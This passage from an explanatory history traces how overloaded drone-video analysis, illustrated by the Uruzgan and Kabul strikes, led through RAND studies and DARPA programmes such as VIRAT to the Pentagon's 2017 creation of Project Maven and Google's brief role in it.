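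McHale called the drone crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional" and found that two command posts had failed to analyse the information they had. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the allied forces, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more. The investigation credited the ground commander with patience, but found that the crew had led him to believe the vehicles held only armed insurgents. That finding is hard to reconcile with the transcript, in which his own air controller heard about the possible children more than two hours before the strike. At best, the commander's side received a weakened warning and didn't ask about it.

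### Why the warning changed nothing

*In New Military, Data Overload Can Be Deadly* (Shanker and Richtel, 2011) reported that Air Force and Army officials later saw information overload as an underlying cause of the mistake, because the drone crew had to follow the video while taking part in dozens of chat and radio exchanges. The military also said the deaths were avoidable "if we had just slowed things down and thought deliberately", a remark repeated in ClearanceJobs' *data overload bogging down military* (2011).

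Overload may explain some lapses later in the morning, but it doesn't explain the crucial minutes well. The crew had one group of vehicles to follow. They received the messages about children, read them aloud and argued about them. They also had time, since the commander waited for hours. Blaming overload also puts the least responsibility on the people involved, and in its first public response the US Air Force (2010) had instead listed problems with communication, information exchange, experience and decision-making.

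Poor communication caused harm because the screeners' findings reached the ground commander through a crew that disagreed with them and passed on its doubts as well.

The operations centre in Kandahar could have corrected this, because it had the Predator's video on a giant screen and could reach the commander by satellite phone. But the captain on duty had been in the job for three weeks, and he didn't wake the three more senior officers, who were asleep. "I just monitored and saw what happened," he told McHale. His log has no entries for two hours after 5:36, when the first report of a child came in.

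The evidence is strongest that the crew expected to see fighters. When they noticed cold spots on the passengers' chests in the infrared picture, the pilot said that men there hid weapons under their clothes to avoid identification. On that reasoning, the passengers were suspect whether or not a weapon was visible. A child who helped a man load a car was also described as "guilty". This is confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. The air controller showed it too, telling McHale that people with vehicles in such a poor area were usually Taliban or had their support.

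Rules meant to protect civilians may have made the bias worse. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) argues that the Americans treated the conditions for a lawful strike as criteria to satisfy, and searched the video for weapons, "military-aged males" and movement that looked like a military manoeuvre. In Holder's view, they had decided that a strike was desirable and never asked whether the people in the vehicles might not be insurgents, but they did not knowingly pass civilians off as fighters.

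This explains why so much of the talk about children in the transcript concerned their exact age. If the task is to establish that the passengers are men of fighting age, a child is an obstacle, and calling the child a teenager removes that obstacle. A child also suggests that a family is travelling, but the crew didn't pursue that possibility. They discussed how children might affect the rules on using force, and the pilot said he was not too worried because that judgement belonged to the ground commander.

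Holder wrote for Article 36, a group that campaigns for tighter limits on weapons. His account suggests that a checklist works poorly when the people filling it in have already made up their minds. It doesn't show that looser rules would have led to a better decision, and he acknowledges that one strike can't show how common the pattern is.

### What more eyes could fix

Eleven years later, the military again watched a target closely and misidentified it. On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, it followed a white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport, and commanders expected another attack. They mistook containers of water in the car for explosives. A drone strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for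 an American aid organisation.

The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, blamed errors in carrying out the strike, together with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. He also found the video showed a child in the area two minutes before the launch, though he said a viewer could easily have missed the child.

An extra watcher might have caught that child, especially one whose only task was to look for civilians. If two people each miss 30 percent of rare events and their lapses are unrelated, together they miss only 9 percent. But their lapses are probably related, because they are tired at the same hour and have heard the same briefing. That may partly explain why experiments with a second searcher have given mixed results.

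In Uruzgan, the problem arose after someone had noticed the children. The extra analysts in Florida couldn't overrule the drone crew, and the officer watching in Kandahar didn't intervene. If the analysts had been able to speak directly to the ground commander, he would have heard "children" instead of "possible children". That might still have failed, since "possible children" had hardly troubled his air controller.

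Assigning someone to argue that the passengers were civilians might have helped more, and Said recommended something similar after Kabul. That person could have asked for a closer look at the passengers' clothing in daylight, before the helicopters fired. The helicopter crews stopped firing because of the clothing.

More footage would not prevent every mistake, because video shows what people do but seldom who they are. General Herbert Carlisle, who oversaw the Langley analysts in 2014, told The Christian Science Monitor that it was "pretty hard" to tell a Shia from a Sunni from the air. A man loading water looks much like a man loading explosives, and a ninth hour of footage would not necessarily have shown which Ahmadi was loading. That would have taken another source, such as a call to his employer or a checkpoint on the road.

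Software that finds people and vehicles would have added little in either case, because trained people were already watching the right vehicles. It is more useful for footage that one person would otherwise have to watch on 16 screens, or that nobody would watch at all.

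## Attempts to reduce the load before 2017

The simplest remedy for the overload was to hire more analysts, but training each one took most of a year, and the Air Force's intelligence chief, Lieutenant General Larry James, had already ruled out hiring more. He told a conference that the service needed tools so that people would not have to watch video around the clock. "We have to let the machine do all that," he said, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

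The drone's sensor operator sees the same video as the analysts, and troops on the ground often carry a terminal that receives it. RAND suggested that between them they might watch a feed in the analysts' place when nothing urgent was going on, though it thought such missions were still rare and wanted more study first. The Uruzgan strike illustrates the risk. The drone crew and the analysts in Florida were looking at the same vehicles, but it was the analysts who reported the children.

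### Staffing areas instead of aircraft

RAND's most ambitious proposal in 2012 was to assign crews to areas rather than to individual aircraft. An "area crew" at a ground station would handle the live video from every aircraft over a place such as Baghdad. Other analysts would form a shared pool for tasks that could wait hours or days, and would join the area crew when ground units needed more help.

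RAND took the idea from reality television. In a studio's control room, the director watches all the cameras on one wall and sends mobile camera crews to wherever something is starting to happen. If the set gets busy, producers working on old footage come back to help. RAND wanted a senior sergeant or an officer to act as director at the ground station, with a similar wall of video.

This person would also perform what RAND called "PED triage", deciding whether analysts had to watch each video live or could wait. The pool would go through the videos that could wait later, mostly in fast-forward. The Air Force had so far avoided this choice by having somebody watch everything.

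To show how the plan might work, RAND described a fictional day in a Baghdad neighbourhood, based loosely on operations in 2006. One Reaper is overhead all day, and a second, carrying the wide-area sensor Gorgon Stare, joins it for eight hours. The crew starts with five people: an analyst watching the video, a communicator who deals with the ground unit, someone who brings in other intelligence, the director and a personnel manager. The totals below follow RAND's account of who joins and leaves.

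| Time | What happens | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 00:00 | The first Reaper begins its patrol | 5 |
| 04:00 | Radar on a Global Hawk drone starts looking for river crossings | 6 |
| 06:00 | Troops set up a patrol base, and an extra analyst joins in case of an ambush | 7 |
| 07:00 | The base is secure | 6 |
| 10:00 | The second Reaper arrives, and troops start clearing a road of bombs | 8 |
| 12:00 | Another team starts on a second road | 10 |
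| 13:00 | The radar picks up a vehicle near the river, and a patrol investigates | 12 |
| 14:00 | The river patrol ends | 10 |
| 16:00 | The Global Hawk leaves | 9 |
| 16:30 | A unit reports mortar fire, and two patrols go after the source | 14 |
| 18:00 | Both roads are clear | 5 |

At 13:00 the first Reaper leaves the patrol base to follow the troops along the river, and the analyst who has been watching the base continues to do so through the second Reaper's ordinary camera. After the mortar attack, the crew searches recent Gorgon Stare footage for the flash of the launcher and finds it.

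The area crew averages about seven people over the day. Official crews of seven for the two Reapers' ordinary cameras would average just over nine, while the crews of three or four that stations actually used would average fewer than five. The area crew does more work because it also covers the radar and up to four Gorgon Stare windows, but the plan wouldn't have reduced the number of people on duty at a typical station. For example, the five people who join after the mortar attack must already be on duty somewhere. RAND acknowledged this and argued that they would have useful work in the pool until then.

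The scenario also contains some triage that RAND doesn't point out. Gorgon Stare could supply ten or more windows, but the crew never watches more than four at once. Before 13:00, RAND's headcount leaves nobody to watch the second Reaper's ordinary camera.

RAND's example is favourable, since the search for the mortar succeeds and no other neighbourhood needs the same analysts at 16:30. RAND also assumed that the full Gorgon Stare picture could reach the ground station, which was not yet feasible. The director has to scan that picture for threats outside the chosen windows while managing up to a dozen people. The scanning is much like the job that prison guards did badly with 16 screens.

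The plan also lacked a rule for triage. RAND wanted crew size to depend on the mission, but left the number of analysts needed for each kind of mission to later research. It also left open who should search footage that was weeks or months old, so the pool might never have touched most of the backlog. Still, a particular person would have decided what to leave unwatched in each case, and could have reversed that decision within minutes if the situation changed.

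RAND had recommended trying the proposal in an exercise first, but the Air Force didn't adopt it at the time. The stations kept their aircraft-based crews until the switch to analysis and exploitation teams, which Air Combat Command says began in 2019.

Like RAND's area crews, the new teams are not assigned to a particular aircraft, but the Air Force organized them around intelligence problems rather than places. It's unclear how much RAND influenced the change, which came after Project Maven had started.

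### Borrowing from television

Reality television also offered a way to deal with old footage. RAND compared the video from a typical production, which runs 12 to 16 cameras day and night, to the video load of a single ground station. Editors don't rewatch most of the footage because producers type notes during filming, and software attaches the notes to the matching moments in the video. Drop-down menus keep the wording consistent, so an editor can search for an argument or a particular cast member and go straight to the clip.

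Analysts were already typing a running description of drone video into their chat rooms. RAND proposed linking those messages automatically to the footage and storing both in a database that other agencies could search. It also wanted analysts to agree on a standard vocabulary, because a search for "truck" may not find a message about a "pickup".

One intelligence squadron already used some of the software, a commercial archive system, and the Langley station had begun to experiment with it. But an airman told RAND that they had adopted it only because it made PowerPoint slides easier to build.

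The military's most visible attempt to adopt television technology was Valiant Angel. In September 2009, U.S. Joint Forces Command gave a team led by Lockheed Martin a $29 million contract to build a system for storing, searching and sharing drone video. Defense Daily's *Lockheed Martin To Provide U.S. JFCOM With Advanced Video Intel System* compared the system to the technology sports broadcasters use to assemble the day's highlights. The team combined existing commercial products and, according to Lockheed Martin (2010), delivered the first system in just over 90 days.

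In March 2010 Colonel Skip Krakie, the head of the Valiant Angel project, said the system would go to Afghanistan later that month. Miles (2010) reported this for the Pentagon in *New System to Deliver More Intelligence to War fighters*, as did Defense One in *Valiant Angel ships out for Afghanistan* (2010). But U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, decided not to deploy the system as planned. Parts of the technology went into a later video system for the intelligence agencies.

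Sharing was difficult for organisational reasons too. In March 2010, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, told Congress that the Pentagon needed overall guidance on sharing the data its sensors collected (D'Agostino, 2010, *Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance*). The department later set up a team to improve data tagging, which GAO calls a key element of sharing.

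Another idea from sports was the telestrator, the device commentators use to draw circles and arrows over a replay. An analyst could circle a man in a crowd for a colleague instead of describing him in chat. RAND thought this might help during live missions but would do little for the archive, because software can't easily search for a hand-drawn circle. RAND recommended using these marks alongside written tags.

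Tags have a more basic limit, because somebody has to notice a thing before tagging it. *Automatic Association of Chats and Video Tracks for Activity Learning and Recognition* describes software that attaches analysts' call-outs as labels to the moving objects in the video. That saves typing, but a car that no one mentioned still has no label. Television producers have an easier time because they know the cast and roughly what will happen.

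### Searching for behaviour

Software that examined the video itself could get around this limit. In 2008, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began funding such a system, called the Video and Image Retrieval and Analysis Tool (VIRAT). It was meant to let analysts set an alert for something on a live feed and search a huge archive for earlier examples of it.

VIRAT looked mainly for actions, such as digging or getting into a vehicle. In Route Fifty's *New analysis tools help troops sift through mountains of video data* (2011), the programme's manager, Mita Desai, explained that insurgents often dressed and drove like everyone around them, so "it is activity that matters". A sister programme, PerSEAS, did similar work for wide-area imagery. Dark Reading's *DARPA sharpens focus on video analysis technology* reported Desai as saying that the aim was to make analysts more efficient, not to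 replace them.

DARPA set targets for each of three phases, which Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA’s VIRAT* lists. They are goals and not results.

| Phase | Events to find in the archive | False alarms allowed per hour of archive video | Events to find live | False alarms allowed per hour of live video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 8 | 75% | 12 |
| 2 | 90% | 4 | 85% | 6 |
| 3 | 95% | 2 | 95% | 2 |

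The first-phase target for live video allowed 600 false alarms an hour across 50 feeds, and the final target still allowed 100. An analyst already watching a feed might have found the alerts more distracting than helpful.

A detector with the same error rate is much more useful for searching archived video. A month of video from one camera lasts 720 hours and would produce up to 1,440 false alarms. At ten seconds each, an analyst could dismiss them all in four hours, but would need 18 working weeks to watch the whole month at normal speed.

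Three teams received contracts in 2008. Two years later DARPA chose the team led by Kitware, a software company in New York State, to continue. *An End-to-End System for Content-Based Video Retrieval using Behavior, Actions, and Appearance* (Hoogs, Perera and colleagues, 2015) describes the system that came out of this work.

The software first cancels out the camera's movement by lining up each frame with the next. It then finds whatever is still moving, tracks it from frame to frame and classifies it as a person, a vehicle or something else. For each track, it calculates numbers describing shape and motion and stores them in an index. To search for an action, an analyst picks a clip of it, and the software ranks the tracks by how closely their numbers match the clip's. The analyst marks some results as right or wrong, and the software ranks the tracks again.

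The researchers tested it on about two hours of aerial video containing 1,651 tracks. They started one search with a clip of a person carrying something, an action that made up about 8 percent of the labelled events. At first, four of the other top results were correct. After two rounds of feedback, eight of the top ten were correct.

A search for someone carrying a shovel was closer to what the military needed. It returned three correct results in the top 20 at first and seven after one round of feedback, but a second round brought no improvement. Random selection would have found one or two. In a search for people interacting with a vehicle, the number rose from three to six. The system did much better on a search for backpacks in video from ground cameras, where the number rose from three to 17.

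Hoogs and colleagues had shown that an analyst could find a rare action without watching all the video. But readers can't tell from the top 20 results how many shovels the software missed, and the paper doesn't compare the system with DARPA's targets. The researchers estimated that about 7 percent of the people moving in the aerial video had shovels. If only one in a thousand did, which might be more realistic for an ordinary town, most of the top 20 would probably be wrong. The Air Force Research Laboratory later adopted the system for its own analysts, Airforce Technology reported.

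DARPA's Mind's Eye programme, under way by early 2011 with 12 research teams, studied visual intelligence in general. Computer vision had made steady progress with what DARPA called the "nouns" of a scene, such as a person or a car, so Mind's Eye concentrated on the "verbs". According to Airforce Technology, DARPA wanted machines to recognise activity in full-motion video and reason about it. For example, a machine would work out that a man who walked behind a wall with a bag and came back without it had probably left it there. It is unclear how well the programme's methods would have worked on drone footage.

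### What was ready in 2013

In its 2012 study, RAND judged that automatic target recognition, software that picks out particular kinds of objects, was not ready to replace analysts in watching video. Nobody had yet determined how fast and accurate it would need to be. *Motion Imagery Processing and Exploitation (MIPE)*, by a second RAND team (Cordova, Millard and colleagues, 2013), assessed the available tools and recommended that the Air Force use near-term ones, such as background subtraction, to direct analysts to the important frames.

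Background subtraction keeps a running estimate of what each part of the picture normally looks like. When a group of pixels changes, the software marks it as a possible moving object. It doesn't need to be trained on examples of cars, and an engineer can see why it marked a given spot.

Motion-detection software can't tell a car from a goat, though, and a car that stays parked becomes part of the background. The software can also mistake moving leaves, rain, snow and shadows for objects, according to Tennessee State University. It is most useful for watching an empty road at night, where almost anything that moves is worth checking, and much less useful for watching a market.

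Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory used the same principle in Persistics, a system for wide-area imagery that separated movement from the unchanging scene. According to the ACLU, the laboratory said the system could track thousands of objects across 100 square kilometres and list every place where a particular vehicle had appeared. Earth Imaging Journal's *Persistics* reported that the system cut analysis from hours or days to minutes. These claims came from the developers and their government partners, and the accuracy of a vehicle's list of locations depends on how well the software distinguishes it from similar vehicles.

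Cordova and colleagues also advised the Air Force to concentrate on specific targets and environments, such as trucks in open desert, because a tool that could find anything anywhere was not realistic. They wanted standard tests too, using video in which people had already marked the right answers. Without such tests, a buyer could hardly compare one company's score of 90 percent with another's.

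### Why aerial video was so difficult

Engineers had been working on the problem for decades. According to SCSP, recognition software improved gradually in the 1980s and 1990s but remained sensitive to weather, lighting and terrain. A 1999 briefing, *AVS Technology Assessment*, listed recognizing human activity from aircraft as a capability that developers had yet to demonstrate.

Most of this software relied on features designed by hand. One widely used method, which VIRAT also included, divides a small image patch into cells and counts the edges running in each direction in each cell. A standing person seen from the side produces mostly vertical edges, with a curve at the top for the head. A second program learns from examples which edge counts usually mean "person". Training adjusts how much each count matters, but the engineer has already chosen to count edges.

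Objects in drone video cover so few pixels that there are few edges to count. DARPA warned VIRAT's bidders that each pixel would typically cover 20 to 30 centimetres of ground. At that scale, a car is about 15 to 22 pixels long, a man seen from directly above is about two pixels across the shoulders, and a shovel handle is much narrower than one pixel. Adults in the sharper VIRAT footage were about 30 pixels tall, but the system also had to cope with people only 10 pixels tall.

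Burns (2001), in *Detecting Independently Moving Objects and Their Interactions in Georeferenced Airborne Video*, explained that the camera's own movement makes it hard to tell whether an object is moving at all. Software can compensate by aligning the frames, but a sudden zoom may disrupt the alignment. Once the frames are aligned, on-screen text such as coordinates appears to slide across the picture, so VIRAT had to find and mask it.

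Haze makes edges fainter. In infrared, brightness represents heat, and the operator can choose whether warm objects appear white or black. A rule that looks for bright figures on dark ground fails when the operator switches warm objects to black. Engineers could write a correction for each of these problems, but a hazy infrared picture from a turning aircraft might need several at once, and the corrections could interfere with each other.

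### Learning from labelled pictures

In 2012 a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto won a large image-recognition contest called ImageNet. Its five best guesses did not include the right answer for about 15 percent of the test pictures, compared with about 26 percent for the runner-up, which used hand-designed features. Within a few years, most researchers in the field had switched to neural networks.

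A neural network of this kind passes a picture through many layers of small filters. Each filter is a set of numbers that start out random. During training, the network assigns a label to a picture, and a program compares that label with one a person supplied. The program then adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the first layers usually respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers to larger patterns such as wheels. Engineers still design the layers, but they no longer have to decide which patterns identify a truck.

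Engineers could train neural networks to handle hazy or infrared drone video by adding labelled examples of each. The networks could also find objects in a single frame, so they could detect parked cars that earlier methods had treated as background.

A neural network might need thousands of labelled examples of each kind of object, and its mistakes were harder to explain. Small changes to the pixels that a person might not notice could cause it to misidentify an object. It also could not recover detail that the camera had never recorded, such as the handle of that shovel.

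The early successes were also in recognising objects rather than actions. A network could find a man and a truck in one frame without recognising that the man was burying a bomb, and VIRAT's goal was to recognise such actions. The photographs in ImageNet mostly showed large objects from ground level, so they gave a network little training in recognising trucks from thousands of feet up. The Air Force had hundreds of thousands of hours of suitable video, but people would first have to go through some of it and draw boxes around the trucks.

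## The decision to create Project Maven

In 2013 John Shanahan said that his Air Force analysts analysed every second of their drone video. By early 2017 he was a lieutenant general in the Pentagon's intelligence office, and he told an industry group that, for the first time he could remember, the military had a greater shortage of processing, exploitation and dissemination (PED) than of aircraft. According to Defense News, he gave the example of a visit to Baghdad by Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition. Kendall had seen video from a tactical drone and asked who was analysing it, but nobody was.

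Both of Shanahan's statements may be true. The Air Force assigned crews to its Predators and Reapers, but tactical drones are smaller aircraft that support units on the ground, and their video didn't necessarily go to an Air Force station. One anecdote can't show how much of that video went unwatched, but it suggests that some of the worst gaps were outside the system RAND had studied.

Shanahan recalled in a 2021 podcast from ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, that he gave the problem to Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel and intelligence officer on his staff. They found nothing in the department that troops could use within six months to a year, but companies told them that computer vision could already do the job.

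*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, instead credits Cukor with the idea. One of Cukor's colleagues paid a San Francisco start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. In the demonstration, a white dot appeared on the screen whenever the model found a particular object. The demonstration impressed Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, who had the authority to start a programme.

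Shanahan also had to explain why the military shouldn't just hire more analysts. He told a conference covered in Trajectory's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017) that adding 1,000 was "neither realistic nor feasible" under the existing budget. That would have been a large increase, since about 1,100 analysts could have provided full crews for all the Air Force's drone video in 2011. But cost alone doesn't rule out hiring them, because the roughly $70 million that Project Maven started with would have paid 1,000 people $70,000 each for a year.

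His better argument, reported in Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission* (2017), was that analysts spent 80 percent of their time on mundane tasks associated with staring at video. An analyst who saw something usually typed it into a spreadsheet. A thousand recruits would have spent most of their time on the same tasks, and the Air Force was already struggling to keep the analysts it had.

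### What Work ordered

Work signed the founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), on 26 April 2017. The name Project Maven came from a Pentagon office that was already applying machine learning to overhead imagery and began working with Shanahan's team.

The team's first task was to "augment or automate" PED for video from tactical and medium-altitude drones, in support of the campaign against the Islamic State group (ISIS). Work left open whether the software would augment PED by helping analysts as they watched the video, or automate it by taking over some of the watching.

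He gave the team three tasks. It had to organise data labelling and build, buy or adapt the algorithms. It had to identify what computing power it needed and how to get it. It also had to integrate the software with existing military programmes in 90-day "sprints", a software industry term for short rounds of work that each produce something usable.

In the memo, the 90 days apply only to integrating the software, so labelling had no such deadline, although Government Executive described the work as three phases of 90 days each.

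The first algorithms were to detect objects, classify them and alert analysts. If that went well, the team would move on to other kinds of intelligence. Work also told the team to consolidate all existing defence intelligence projects that used AI, a wide remit for a team that began with six people.

Cukor ran the team, Shanahan directed it, and the under secretary of defense for intelligence oversaw it. The team also reported to Work every month, and its first update was due five days after he signed the memo. A steering group drawn from the intelligence office, the Joint Staff, the armed services and the Pentagon's lawyers also oversaw the team. The department's testing office and inspector general received copies of the memo, but Work gave them no specific role.

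This arrangement let senior officials follow the project's progress and remove obstacles, but it made no one responsible for checking which footage the software caused analysts to miss. Work, an Obama appointee who had stayed on to help the new administration, left that summer.

### What he left open

Work expected the software to reduce the "human factors burden" of analysing video, produce more useful intelligence and improve military decisions. He didn't define the burden, but engineers use "human factors" for the ways people's bodies and minds affect their work, so he presumably meant the fatigue and lapses of attention that come with watching a screen for hours.

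These aims can conflict. If software shows analysts only a tenth of the footage, their workload falls sharply, but they may miss an important clip. Work did not say how much lost intelligence would be acceptable in return for a lighter workload.

Work also set no accuracy standard. DARPA had given VIRAT's developers numerical targets, but Work's memo has none for recall (the share of real objects that the software flags) or precision (the share of its flags that are real). He also didn't require the team to compare the software with the analysts it was supposed to help. Manson later told The Wire China that the team struggled to say whether algorithms were better or worse than people, partly because it had no baseline for people.

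There was no rule for handling footage that the software passed over. Analysts might still have to watch it live, check a sample, or keep it for later review. Under the old system, supervisors knew which feeds they were leaving unwatched, but software can pass over a clip without anyone knowing there was a decision to make about it.

It would be unfair to expect all this from a short founding memo, and Work ordered a fuller directive within three months. The team did set some requirements. In a November 2017 interview with the military journal Over the Horizon (2018), Shanahan said the first round of software would have a limited number of minimum and desired performance requirements.

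The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) found that the team had monitored its contractors closely, but with provisional metrics and procedures that it had never formally documented. The team produced written procedures during the review. The evaluation covered contract management, not how accurately the software detected objects. The Inspector General's office had completed a separate evaluation of Project Maven in 2019, but it is classified, so stricter standards may exist that have not been made public.

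### Why drone video came first

Experts in industry and universities had advised the Pentagon to start with a narrow problem that had plenty of data, where lives weren't at stake and an occasional failure wouldn't be disastrous. The department chose drone video on that basis, according to Allen (2017) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Much of the work of analyzing the video was counting cars and people and typing the totals into a spreadsheet or PowerPoint slide.

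Allen also wrote that no one ever looked at most of the sensor data. That doesn't fit well with the evidence that Air Force crews watched their feeds live, although it may be more accurate for tactical drones and wide-area sensors.

The technology was ready too. In Defense One's *How Will The Pentagon Create Its AIs?* (2017), Cukor said the department was starting with computer vision because of breakthroughs in research on self-driving cars. The team could limit the job to finding 38 kinds of object. It also had plenty of video from the war against ISIS, which made up about 95 percent of what American drones and other aircraft were filming, according to Government Executive.

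About 60 percent of the video was of no interest because the aircraft was flying to or from the place it was meant to watch, and clouds spoiled some of the rest. Even crude software that set aside only those parts, without recognising any objects, would have more than halved the footage. The team also wanted to find the parts where something was happening.

Shanahan said in the second part of his interview with Over the Horizon (2018) that the team began with the ScanEagle, a small drone, because it was not a "programme of record", meaning an established programme with its own managers and budget. The Air Force's ground stations belonged to such a programme, which he said was worth a billion dollars, and its managers didn't want a start-up's algorithm to break it.

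The stakes of analyzing drone video depend on what the analyst is doing. Miscounting parked cars in last week's footage is unlikely to kill anyone. But the analysts in the Uruzgan strike were also doing PED, and their reports of children and a possible rifle affected what the drone crew told the ground force. Work's memo covers both live watching and later review without distinguishing between them.

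Allen acknowledged that the same video could help determine whether a person was taking part in hostilities and could therefore be attacked. Soon after the project began, three Harvard legal scholars warned in *The Pentagon's New Algorithmic-Warfare Team* that "data-labeling" sounded harmless but might involve deciding whether someone on the screen was a fighter or a civilian (Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum, 2017). The concern would be greatest if the labels included something like "hostile" and much smaller if they were limited to "person" and "truck", although somebody would still have to decide what a person near a truck was doing.

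Shanahan answered that intelligence analysts only give advice, and someone else decides whether to fire. That is formally correct, but the person deciding may have little besides their advice to rely on. When the memo came out, Breaking Defense pointed out that whoever prepares the information for the boss often does much of the deciding, as congressional staff and military aides know.

### Relief for analysts or a way in for AI

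There is good evidence that Shanahan wanted to help his analysts. He had complained about the shortage of PED before the memo, and in the Over the Horizon interview he said he wanted them to have time to think and consider contrarian views. He avoided the word "automate" because he feared leaders would take people away too soon, and he didn't claim the software would save any jobs.

Cukor had a somewhat different goal, hoping that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. Analysts can use the time that software saves to think harder about one feed or to cover a second one. Both would relieve the overload, but only the first would give an analyst more time to judge what is on the screen.

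But Work opened the memo with a different problem, writing that the military had to make better use of AI to keep its advantages over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". He was the chief architect of the Third Offset Strategy, an AI-centred plan to regain a technological lead over Russia and China, so he can hardly have meant mainly ISIS.

Manson told The Wire China that he saw nuclear weapons and then precision-guided weapons as the sources of America's earlier advantages, and expected AI and autonomy to be the next. He sometimes attended the "Breakfast Club", a group of defence and intelligence officials who met to work out how to keep that lead, and Cukor attended too. According to Manson, the team tested its software in the Middle East and Africa because American drones were already flying and producing data there, though China was the larger worry.

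Shanahan shared the worry, telling Over the Horizon that China was investing billions of dollars in AI and that he could imagine the United States losing a war if it didn't do the same. He also recalled that when Work assigned the project to the intelligence office, Work told him, "This is not an intelligence thing. This is a department thing." The office got the job because nobody else was moving fast enough.

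The drone video overload was a real problem, but it was also a convenient first one for people who wanted AI throughout the military. Officials said openly that they were using it to introduce AI. Shanahan told Government Executive that everyone had advised him not to take on too much at first. The plan was to solve a manageable problem, show early wins and then "start to open Pandora's box".

It is harder to establish whether Cukor and his backers intended from the start to use AI to choose targets. Manson writes in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from her 2026 book, that sorting drone footage was only the ostensible aim and that they always wanted to target people and objects with AI. Cukor also wanted to bring intelligence directly into combat operations, reduce mistaken attacks on civilians and friendly troops, and use defence spending to stop American AI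 companies from looking for customers in China.

Her evidence comes largely from interviews with the people involved, including Cukor, who spoke to her every Friday for a year. But Project Maven was already famous for targeting by the time of the interviews, so its founders had reason to say that targeting had been the plan all along. Kraus, whose review is favourable, says she may sometimes have been given a curated account of events.

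However, statements from 2017 support her. In May, Shanahan listed targeting among the uses he saw for the technology. In November, he said analysts could already see boxes around objects and the next step was to add map locations, which "will allow for targeting and other operational activities". Manson told The Wire China that for several years even internal discussions avoided the word "targeting", but the project's director was using it with journalists.

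Cukor was more careful in public. He said in July 2017 that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon", and that decision-making would need another debate. This is compatible with what Manson reports, because software can be part of the targeting process, finding a vehicle and calculating its position, while a person decides whether to attack it.

Work's aims went further still. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson told Hendrix (2026) that Work had described always seeing AI as a step towards autonomy. One form, "autonomy at rest", would be a digital system that found targets and matched them with weapons. The other, "autonomy on the move", would put AI into drones and other machines. Her account is convincing for Cukor and Work, but the evidence suggests that Shanahan wanted to relieve his analysts and expected targeting to follow.

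The memo included no measure of how much analysts missed or how much time they lost, and the project's wider purpose helps explain why. A project meant only to relieve analysts might have started with those measurements. Maven was also a pilot project for AI, so it had to get something into the field before its supporters lost interest, and its deadline was the end of the year. Cukor believed that the only way to improve AI was to use it in real wars before it was reliable.

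### Buying software quickly

Project Maven began without its own budget. According to Trajectory's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, the Pentagon needed Congress to approve a transfer of $70 million, and the team had funding within two months of the memo. The $70 million was less than 1 percent of the $7.4 billion the department reportedly spent on AI and related areas in 2017.

None of the six founding members was an AI expert. Allen reports that their first job was to find partners who were, and to get to know the analysts who would use the software. Normally, one Pentagon organisation defined what a product had to do, others developed and produced it, and another fielded it, each waiting for the previous one to finish. This usually took years. Cukor's team ran the labelling, computing and software development at the same time and showed analysts unfinished versions of the software.

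Shanahan told Over the Horizon that by November 2017 the Project Maven team had bought everything under the standard defence acquisition rules. He had special powers to move faster but hadn't used them. The team's methods were unusual, and people often describe the project as going outside normal procurement. Shanahan gave much of the credit to Cukor, an intelligence officer and qualified acquisition specialist who could tell when an official was wrong about what the rules forbade.

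The team invited companies of any size to propose solutions, paid for early work and then gave more money to those that did well. Within about four months it had contracts with four start-ups. All four received the same data and wrote different algorithms so that the team could compare them. Shanahan called this the "Darwinism approach". A separate company helped with the labelling. *Project Maven Industry Day Pursues Artificial Intelligence for DoD Challenges* (Pellerin, 2017) reported that more than 100 companies attended the team's industry day in Maryland in October.

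Manson told Hendrix that Cukor would not break the law but was less concerned about breaking policy, and that some team members admitted to cutting corners. The inspector general later found that the team had properly managed four contracts and a research agreement with Carnegie Mellon University. These dated from September 2018 to February 2020, so the finding doesn't cover the original purchases.

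The team's speed weakened oversight. Hand-offs between organisations are slow, but each one gives somebody outside the development team a chance to object. In Project Maven, the people who chose the suppliers were also under pressure to deliver by December.

### Google joins and leaves

Cukor wanted Google more than any other company. According to Manson's interview with Hendrix, Cukor first approached DeepMind, Google's best-known AI laboratory, but got no reply. He then tried the research group Google Brain, also without success, and ended up with Google Cloud, which was looking for customers. The contract dated from September 2017, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). It went through another contractor, ECS Federal, and The Intercept (2018) described this arrangement as an attempt to conceal Google's involvement.

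Google was to supply algorithms to detect and classify objects in drone video. Cukor also hoped for a "Google Earth for war", a map that would show where those objects were and what else the military knew about them. In November 2017, Shanahan said a big internet company he didn't name was working on wide-area imagery from the Reaper. The company was probably Google, since he later said Google had joined two months after the start-ups.

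Many Google employees learned of the contract from an internal mailing list in early 2018. Conger and Cameron made it public that March in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. A Google spokesperson told them that the company was providing open-source programming tools for recognising objects in unclassified data. The spokesperson said the technology flagged images for people to review and was "for non-offensive uses only".

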